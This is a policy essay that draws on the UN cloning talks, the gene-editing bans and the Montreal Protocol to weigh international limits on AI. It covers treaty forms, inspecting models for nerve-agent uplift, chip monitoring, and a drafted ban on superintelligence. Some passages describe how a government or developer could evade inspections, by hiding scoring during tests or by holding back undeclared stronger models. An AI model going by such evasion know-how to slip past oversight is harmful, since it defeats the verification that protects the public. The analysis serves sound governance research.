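To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg cell with the nucleus of a body cell from an adult, then make the egg divide. In *reproductive* cloning, a doctor would place the resulting embryo in a woman's womb, and the child would have almost the same genes as the adult. In *therapeutic* cloning, scientists would instead take stem cells from the embryo when it is a few days old, which destroys it, in the hope of growing tissue for patients.

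Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep by cloning in 1996. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2006) recounts that an Italian doctor later announced plans to clone a human being. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning only. Agreement looked easy because UNESCO's members had already declared the practice contrary to human dignity in 1997, and nobody at the UN defended it.

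The United States, Costa Rica, Italy and many others wanted the treaty against reproductive cloning to ban therapeutic cloning too, because they thought it wrong to create a human embryo in order to destroy it. According to a United Nations press release, the United States also argued that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be difficult to enforce if laboratories could clone embryos for research. This argument is serious because implanting a cloned embryo looks just like ordinary fertility treatment. Ten states that had sponsored the original resolution, including Italy, Spain and Uganda, turned against banning only reproductive cloning.

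Britain, China, Japan and others hoped that therapeutic cloning would lead to new treatments, and wanted each country to decide for itself whether to allow it. By the autumn of 2003 the Assembly's legal committee had two rival drafts, one with 45 sponsors, including Costa Rica and the United States, and one from Belgium with 14. Both would have banned reproductive cloning. The Belgian draft would have let states choose between a ban, a moratorium and regulation for other forms, according to UN News. Britain had at first wanted no international rule on research, so it had already compromised by accepting this.

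In November 2003, Iran proposed on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference that the UN committee considering a treaty on human cloning postpone the matter for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) counts 17 states as absent, any one of which could have defeated the motion by voting against it. France and Germany voted to delay the treaty they had proposed, presumably because they feared the committee would choose a wider version. The United States and Costa Rica voted against the delay.

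The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but neither side compromised. In November 2004, Italy proposed a non-binding declaration in place of both treaties, which spared the committee another close vote. The following votes on that declaration come from the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* and *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

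| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2005 | Should the text ban reproductive cloning outright, and other forms only so far as they offend human dignity? (Belgium's amendment) | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| 18 February 2005 | Should the committee approve the declaration? | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | Should the General Assembly adopt it? | 84 | 34 | 37 |

Of the UN's 191 members at the time, 44% voted for the declaration. Under its terms, states should prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. In English, "inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would condemn all cloning, or "to the extent that", which could permit cloning for research. The French and Spanish versions have only the second meaning. Britain voted against the text because people could read it as a total ban. South Africa, which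 allows therapeutic cloning under strict regulation, found the same words compatible with its policy and abstained.

Reproductive cloning was the one practice that every government opposed, but the declaration's main clauses do not single it out, because Belgium's amendment failed by three votes. Only the preamble mentions it, in a reference to what UNESCO had said eight years earlier.

The final vote does not reliably show what states would permit. Norway and Canada prohibited both kinds of cloning at home and still voted no. Norway's delegate said that the text lacked consensus, according to the United Nations (2005), and Canada's delegate worried that it was ambiguous. Singapore's delegate complained that others had "hijacked" an initiative on which everyone agreed.

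**Why it failed.** The behaviour of the two sides makes sense if most of their members ranked the possible results like this:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of a total ban | A treaty against all cloning | No treaty | A treaty against reproductive cloning only |
| Supporters of a narrow ban | A treaty against reproductive cloning only | No treaty | A treaty against all cloning |

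Supporters of a total ban could see a narrow treaty as worse than none because it might seem to approve of destroying embryos for research. A narrow treaty would also have taken away their best means of pressure, since everyone wanted the ban on cloned babies. With the votes almost evenly split, neither side could get its first choice, and each preferred no treaty to the other side's.

Arsanjani, who worked in the UN's legal office, thinks the talks show how lawmaking can reach an impasse when negotiations lose their secular tone. Religion did make compromise harder, but a secular dispute could fail in the same way. For example, campaigners who want to ban all autonomous weapons that target people may see a protocol against a few extreme types as permission for the rest. Before proposing a narrow rule on AI, a government should therefore find out whether those who want a wider one would prefer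 the narrow rule to nothing. It could also offer them a clause stating that omission from the treaty does not imply approval, and a date for reconsidering the wider ban.

More scientific evidence would probably not have settled the matter. Experts briefed the delegates in 2002, and the world's science academies advised them to ban reproductive cloning and allow research. But according to Arsanjani, supporters of a total ban were unenthusiastic about further briefings. Their opponents expected governments to become less inclined to ban therapeutic cloning as they learned more about its medical promise.

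In 2007, United Nations University's *Expect birth of first human clone soon, says UNU report* recommended, as the most politically viable option, a binding ban on reproductive cloning that left each country free to permit strictly controlled research. The same year, scientists turned ordinary skin cells into stem cells similar to those taken from embryos, which removed much of the reason for therapeutic cloning. A UNESCO working group recommended a treaty in 2008, withdrew that recommendation in 2009 and renewed it in 2010, but the member states still could not agree and dropped the idea in 2011.

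Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned baby. National bans are part of the reason, along with the dangers of the procedure and the small demand for it. The norm against reproductive cloning was older than the 2005 declaration, and several governments announced on the day of the vote that the text would not change their policies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* therefore overstates the declaration's effect when it cites it as a precedent that "established a crucial global norm".

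### Gene-edited babies

In the 2005 declaration, the Assembly also called on states to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists call this kind of editing *heritable* because the twins could pass the changes on to their children, unlike the changes doctors can make to a patient's blood cells.

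Chinese guidelines already forbade what the scientist had done, but they carried no criminal penalty. A court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, and he served three years in prison. According to Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025), he continues to research gene editing without the Chinese government's support. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a womb. China had voted against the UN's declaration on cloning, but its law against cloned babies is now stricter than those of many states that voted for the declaration.

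Scientists mostly asked for a conditional prohibition on heritable human genome editing. In March 2019, researchers and ethicists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium until governments agreed on an international framework (Yeager, *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*). In 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium (Flinn 2025, *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*). A Chinese guideline bans clinical research but could allow it once scientists understand the risks and society broadly agrees (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*).

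In 2026 there is still no worldwide treaty on heritable human gene editing. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine allows doctors to alter human genes only if they do not aim to change those of any descendants. It binds the 29 countries that have ratified it, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). National bans cover more countries. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey, found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice.

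This broad agreement has mostly worked so far without a treaty. It depends on low demand for embryo editing. Demand is low because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening several embryos and implanting an unaffected one. But it may grow. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients treated by gene editing can still pass the faulty gene to their children. A clinic that wanted to edit embryos for them would need only one country without a ban.

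National bans could restrain some uses of AI in the same way, if few people want the use and it is hard to carry out. Heritable editing requires an embryo, a fertility clinic and nine months of pregnancy, and involves several people who might report it. A ban is less likely to restrain sexual deepfakes, because one person can make one with a computer in a few minutes.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, which committed them to research but not to cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs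 by the end of the century, and they later decided to end it. The protocol's 198 parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state around 2040.

Scientific assessments described the damage and also helped the parties decide which uses to allow. Panels report to the parties at least every four years, and one of them deals with technology and costs. Its members, many from companies that used the chemicals, checked whether each use had a substitute that worked yet. The parties could then allow exceptions, such as one for asthma inhalers until manufacturers had redesigned them.

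The parties also made it costly to stay out. They banned trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined and agreed to stop importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country outside the protocol would lose suppliers and customers but could regain them by joining.

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals at first because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. Developing countries also had ten more years to cut their use of the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

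Finally, the parties can speed up the cuts without a new treaty. They try for consensus, but if it fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of both the developing countries and the others. The change then binds every party. In practice the parties have adjusted the schedules by consensus, perhaps because a state that can't block a decision has more reason to bargain over it. Adding a new chemical is harder and binds only the states that ratify the amendment.

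All this was easier because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs. The largest, DuPont, resisted limits for years, but in 1988 it promised to stop production, and it expected to sell the replacements. Many of these were expensive and not yet ready when governments signed the protocol, and the coming ban gave companies a reason to develop them. One group of replacements turned out to warm the climate, and in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those as well.

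Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018, they reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and measurements in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### What carries over to AI

**Substitutes.** Families with refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care whether the coolant was a CFC. Similarly, a student can get help with mathematics from a tutoring system that gives hints instead of answers, and a film studio can use an image generator that refuses to undress people. Banning the harmful version takes little from these users and may encourage companies to improve the alternative, as it did with CFCs. But a government that wants to identify its critics has no use for a system that can't identify them. AI help with pathogens falls in between,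 because most biologists could manage with a model that refuses a few dangerous requests, but some vaccine researchers could not.

**Trade measures.** Countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to states outside an agreement. This could support a limit on training powerful models, but it would do little about models that people have already downloaded. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures were fairer than present export controls, because any country could escape them by accepting the same rules as everyone else. If the United States kept its restrictions on China regardless of what China agreed to, those restrictions would give China no reason to join.

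Many poorer countries want computing power and trained staff more than they want bans, so a fund could attract them to an agreement, as the ozone fund attracted China and India in the 1990s. That fund paid factories to stop using a harmful chemical, so the money directly reduced the damage. But a government could also use computers bought for hospitals to sort through its citizens' messages, so donors would need to set conditions on their use.

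**Adjustable limits** are the easiest feature to copy. Governments could write the purpose of a rule into a treaty and put the technical thresholds in an annex that a large majority can change. Powerful states might accept this if the majority could move an existing threshold but not add a new ban, which is roughly how the Montreal Protocol works. It should be possible to loosen the limits as well as tighten them. After Asilomar, biologists accepted strict rules partly because they could expect the NIH to relax them if the danger proved smaller than feared.

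Studying a problem before restricting anything, as governments did under the Vienna Convention, suits AI less well than it suited ozone loss. Finke points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential, and would therefore set limits first and work out later when to relax them. This reasoning is sound if the danger is severe and irreversible. But governments found the Vienna Convention easy to sign because it required almost nothing of them, and a treaty that began with limits would be harder to sign. For uses such as tutoring or medical diagnosis, where officials can withdraw a bad system, studying the effects first is still better.

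## Making an agreement binding and checking that it is kept

A government that has accepted a rule on AI can still ignore it. It is less likely to do so if the rule is legally binding, somebody would notice a breach, and other countries could penalize the government for it. Most existing texts on AI are weak on at least two of these three points.

### Four legal forms

| Form | AI example | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
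|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | UNESCO's, against social scoring and mass surveillance | Nobody | 193 states adopted it in 2021 |
| Framework convention | The Council of Europe's, on AI and human rights | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Not in force |
| Existing treaty | The Chemical Weapons Convention, applied to nerve agents designed with AI | Its 193 parties | The ban applies already; developers have no new duties |
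| New treaty | A ban on developing superintelligence | States that join | Researchers have written a draft; no state is negotiating one |

The UNESCO Recommendation has wider support than any other text against particular uses of AI, but it is not binding and does not define social scoring or mass surveillance.

UNESCO's follow-up has been gentle. Members are supposed to report every four years on what they have done. UNESCO also offers governments a questionnaire, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which more than 70 countries have started or completed. The answers mostly show gaps in laws, skills and equipment. They can help a government prepare to regulate AI, but they are unlikely to reveal that its welfare offices secretly score people.

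National laws are a better test. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions, only twelve dealt with surveillance, and at least eight of those were in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. UNESCO had little to do with these eight, because the European Commission published its first list of bans seven months before UNESCO's members adopted theirs. Campaigners can still remind a government of what it endorsed, but this will not work on the United States, which was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and has given notice that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

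**The Council of Europe convention.** The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI binds only those that *ratify* it, or formally accept its duties, usually after a vote in parliament. Signing comes first and mainly announces an intention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that 20 states and the EU had signed by 23 October 2026, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting each EU member separately gives 47 countries, slightly fewer than the fifty-odd in some counts. Only the EU had ratified, at a meeting in Moldova on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

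The convention needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. Even if four more countries ratified it in December 2026, it could not bind anyone before April 2027.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security or to most research on systems not yet in use. Each party can also choose how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", which leaves it more freedom.

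The convention bans no use of AI by name. Parties must consider whether to ban or suspend uses they think are incompatible with human rights, but the decision is theirs. If a Norwegian city let AI choose which families get public housing, Norway would have to make sure that a family could learn about the AI's role and challenge a refusal, but the city could keep using the system.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the Biological Weapons Convention, already covers weapons that a government designs with AI. It is much less clear what the parties should demand of AI developers, whose models might help a terrorist group.

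The convention's inspectorate, the OPCW, held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024 and set up an expert working group the following January (OPCW, 2025). The group published its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), in March 2026. The report has 120 pages and 16 recommendations, and covers subjects including tools useful to the organisation and the risks and signs of misuse, according to a presentation by OPCW (2026). The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* think this work could form the basis of new red lines.

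The working group can only advise. The convention's parties can add chemicals to its lists fairly easily, as they did in 2019 after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. But requiring every party to make developers test their models would probably take a formal amendment, which a single negative vote can defeat. The parties could avoid an amendment by agreeing on guidelines for national laws, since each must already stop people on its territory from making chemical weapons.

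A treaty normally binds states, not companies, so national laws are also necessary. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and passed the law applying it to American firms the next year. A country that joined an AI treaty would similarly have to tell its developers what to test and penalise those that refused.

### Proposals for new treaties

The Global Call's organisers want a treaty with a list of prohibitions, a way to audit compliance and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced AI systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would develop common methods and inspect AI systems from any company or country, possibly with help from the existing network of national AI safety institutes.

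Most of these institutes have expertise but no power. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot make the companies change anything. Independent testers also need companies' permission, and report getting days for a test instead of weeks. A treaty could give inspectors a right to enough time and access, which would be valuable even if states agreed on only one or two prohibitions.

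**A ban on superintelligence.** The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would forbid a kind of development instead of a use. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, and they define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Under their draft, people could go on using existing chatbots, but nobody could train much more powerful ones. It sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

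- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in advance.
- Above 10^24, training is forbidden, with possible exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would have forbidden a model that already existed.

The draft also bans research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations now would need 10^24 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 in two years. Anyone could own up to 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, without monitoring. Training such a model on 16 H100s would take about two years today, but about 81 days in two years' time.

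Whether the draft agreement is worthwhile depends on how great the danger is. Scher and colleagues think that developers are on course to build superintelligence before they can control it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt lasting decades. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand would probably reject a ban on research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft's supporters would also have to accept lost benefits, leaks of sensitive information, the end of America's lead, and new powers that governments could abuse. They also admit that the political will is missing, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

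In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could do enough AI research to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is already out of date. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what existing models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one.

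**When to loosen the limits.** In his July 2026 paper, Finke looks for a condition under which governments could safely raise a limit on training. Ideally it would track the danger, be easy to verify and leave each state some control, but these aims conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed date has arrived, but AI may be no safer by then. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. States could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

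Finke would give his proposed organisation five years to suggest conditions. If the parties could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. This favours governments that want the limits to lapse, since they only have to reject every proposal. Keeping the limits until everyone agrees to lift them would instead favour the most cautious government and would probably put others off joining.

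### Who would notice a breach

In the twenty jurisdictions, 56% of the 127 prohibitions specify no way to detect violations. The share is higher among absolute bans, at 27 of 39 (69%). Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to be in criminal laws and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or bad publicity, while conditional bans usually come under a regulator that already supervises the people concerned.

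Of the prohibitions that provide for detecting breaches, over half rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself. Only 14% of them, or about eight of the full 127, name someone else to do it. Regulators could also learn of breaches from accident reports, but half of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents.

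A rule doesn't always need to say how violations will be detected, because victims can sometimes report them. Theft victims call the police, and a woman who discovers a sexual deepfake of herself can do the same. Relying on victims will not work for a family that never learns why the city refused it a home, or for a dangerous model that nobody has misused yet.

### Inspecting for social scoring

Suppose a treaty bans governments from treating people badly because of a score based on unrelated behaviour, and inspectors suspect a city of refusing homes to people who attend demonstrations. The inspectors could proceed as follows.

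1. **Get a list of systems.** The government declares every AI system that its housing, welfare, education and police offices use, and where each gets its data.
2. **Follow the data.** The inspectors compare the list with contracts, budgets and computer logs. A link from the police database to the housing office would need a good explanation.
3. **Test the system.** They submit 1,000 pairs of invented applicants who are identical except that one of each pair has attended demonstrations. If the system refuses 200 of the demonstrators and 100 of the others, the difference is far too large to be chance.
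4. **Check real decisions.** They examine past applications with the names removed, to see whether real demonstrators did worse than similar people.
5. **Talk to people.** They interview officials in private and contact rejected applicants whom they have chosen at random.

A determined government could hide the score by switching it off during the test, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. It could also send officials a list of names by telephone, or keep the scores at a security agency that inspectors may not enter. The fourth and fifth steps are harder to fake because they concern decisions the government has already made. But they require honest records and applicants who are not afraid to talk, and both are unlikely under a government that punishes demonstrators.

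The inspection would reveal little confidential information from the housing office. Inspectors can use invented applicants, which puts nobody's privacy at risk, and can read real files on the city's own computers without copying them. Welfare offices would have more reason to object, because criminals could use leaked fraud-detection rules to avoid being caught. Security agencies would object most, since inspectors might learn the names of suspects and informants. But if the treaty exempted those agencies, as the Council of Europe's convention largely does, a government could keep the scores in one of them.

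A complaints procedure is therefore more useful here than inspections. Well over 100 states, though not China or the United States, already let individuals take complaints about civil and political rights to a UN committee after failing to get a remedy in national courts.

### Inspecting a model for dangerous abilities

Suppose the treaty forbids companies from releasing a model that substantially helps beginners make a nerve agent. Inspectors could take these steps before a release.

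1. **Identify the model.** The developer hands over a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors can later check that the company released the model they tested.
2. **Question it.** Chemists ask for help with the difficult stages, first with the safeguards on and then with them off, because somebody who steals or downloads the model may remove them.
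3. **Measure the help.** Beginners try a harmless substitute task, with the model or with only the internet.
4. **Apply the threshold.** The inspectors compare the difference with the limit in the treaty.
5. **Test it again.** They repeat the important tests when the developer updates the model or connects it to new tools, such as laboratory robots.

The third step needs many participants. If 5 of 50 beginners succeed with the internet and 10 of 50 with the model, the success rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. But with groups this small, the model's true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 24. With 500 people in each group and the same percentages, the range narrows to a gain of about 6 to 14 points. Recruiting 1,000 beginners takes time, and the developer may have a newer model before the test is finished. Official rules also rarely provide for such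 tests. Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions, one in the EU and one in Britain.

Even a precise test result doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail and estimate the chance of each, but a general-purpose AI system has too many uses for that. One approach is to divide an attack into stages and multiply the chances of success at each. If a group has a 50% chance of getting the ingredients, then a 10% chance of making the poison and then a 20% chance of releasing it, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%. A model that doubles the chance of making the poison raises the total to 2%. However, experts have little evidence for these numbers. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no agreement on the best method, although the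 EU's code of practice tells developers to use the "state of the art". A treaty would therefore do better to set its limit on the test result than on the estimated risk.

**Finding models that nobody declared.** A company could submit a harmless model and keep a stronger one for itself or its government. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring chips to detect this. Under their draft, anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared building. Inspectors would monitor those buildings with cameras, measure their electricity use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result. They could also require slow connections between the chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one.

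Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 such chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would rely partly on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum.

Counting chips is a better way to enforce a ban on superintelligence than a ban on AI help with nerve agents, because such help may need very little computing power. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that their model had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, including a known nerve agent, in under six hours. Making the molecules would have been much harder than designing them, but inspectors counting large data centres would not have noticed the model.

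**What developers and governments would have to reveal.** Inspectors can test a model on the developer's own computers without taking it away. They would still see how it behaves without safeguards, and their notes on which questions worked could themselves be dangerous. Inspecting chips would expose more. Scher and colleagues would require developers to give inspectors access to all the code and data before a medium-sized training run, and these may include medical records and trade secrets. Inspectors could not remove any storage devices, but the agreement's technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it learned. Companies in France or India, for example, could reasonably object to sharing their information this way.

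Inspectors would visit military data centres less often and rely more on automatic monitoring. That may be the only way to persuade armed forces to accept inspections, but it weakens inspections where a government is most likely to hide something. Chips that can prove what they are doing without revealing the data would help, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions need another two to five years of development.

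### Responding to a breach

The easiest response to a violation is to publicize it. Finke expects the great powers to comply with a limit on AI mainly to protect their reputations, because other states could do little to them. A reputation for keeping promises helps a government negotiate its next trade deal, although he is unsure how much trade will matter to a country with very advanced AI. Publicity would probably have less effect on a government that scores its citizens and controls the news.

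Companies have more to lose. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now fine a model's developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and can restrict the model or take it off the market. Losing 450 million potential customers would hurt any large AI company, but not an intelligence agency that builds its own system.

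If a country breaks the agreement, the others can impose sanctions, such as refusing to sell it chips. Scher and colleagues propose giving an accused country only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If it had broken the agreement, the governing council could demand closer monitoring, make it surrender chips or call for sanctions.

Scher and colleagues' draft lets any member, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb another country's AI facilities to prevent superintelligence, and forbids the others to retaliate. They argue that the threat of force would deter violations and that spelling out the conditions for using it would limit abuse. But the council would review an attack only afterwards, and governments make mistakes. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. An attack on a data centre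 in a nuclear-armed country could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

International law also lets parties suspend a treaty if another party seriously violates it. That can deter a country from training a forbidden model, because its rivals could then train one too. Suspension would not work as a deterrent to social scoring, since Canada would gain nothing by scoring Canadians in response to another government scoring its own people.

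### Leaving an agreement

A government that no longer wants to follow a treaty's rules can often withdraw legally. The United States withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Japan's notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, ended the treaty for every member two years later. The drafters of an AI agreement would do better to write it so that it stays in force if one member leaves.

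Finke suggests a notice period of four months for withdrawal, which is shorter than most. He chose it because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so if a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. It would also give the remaining members little time to react if a rival left. Finke would include no right to withdraw if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined. That would make the limits look more permanent, but he warns that a government with no legal way out is more likely to cheat.

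A government that left an agreement banning a use of AI, such as scoring citizens, could start that use the next day. But the notice period would have required it to announce its departure months before, which would at least warn judges, journalists and opposition parties, if the country still had any that were free to act.

### A violator too powerful to punish

The United States, China and Russia can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would similarly let the United States or China block a surprise inspection of its own secret laboratory, because the whole governing council must approve such inspections and those two countries would be its only members at first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, although no party has ever requested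 one.

Scher and colleagues accept this because they think neither country would join on other terms. Their draft would still station inspectors permanently at declared sites, and both governments would keep spying on each other. If one refused to explain a suspicious building, the other could treat the refusal as evidence of a violation and resume its own training. That threat is credible, but carrying it out would restart the race.

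Finke mentions a stronger idea, in which each member holds a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop AI development there by withholding the key. This might work even against a superpower. But if China held a key to American data centres, it might be tempted to withhold it in a dispute over Taiwan, and the United States would have to trust that China could not also shut down hospitals and banks.

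Smaller countries can do more about a superpower's companies than about its government. The EU can exclude an American model from its market, and the Netherlands can refuse to export the machines that make advanced chips. Neither could stop an American or Chinese agency from using a model it already has to read foreigners' messages. A ban on such surveillance would depend almost entirely on the agency's own government, whereas each power has its own reasons to keep a promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons.
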